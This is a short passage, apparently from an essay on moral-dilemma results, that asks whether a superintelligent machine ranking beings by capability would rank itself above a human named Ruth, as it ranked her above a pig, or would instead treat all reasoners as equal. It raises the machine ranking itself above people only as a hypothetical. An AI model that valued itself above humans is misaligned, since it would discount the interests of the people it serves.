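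A superintelligent machine that kept this habit might rank itself above Ruth for the same reason it ranked her above a pig. It might instead agree with Buchanan that everyone who can reason is equal. The results from the dilemmas fit both views, because humans were the most capable beings in them.
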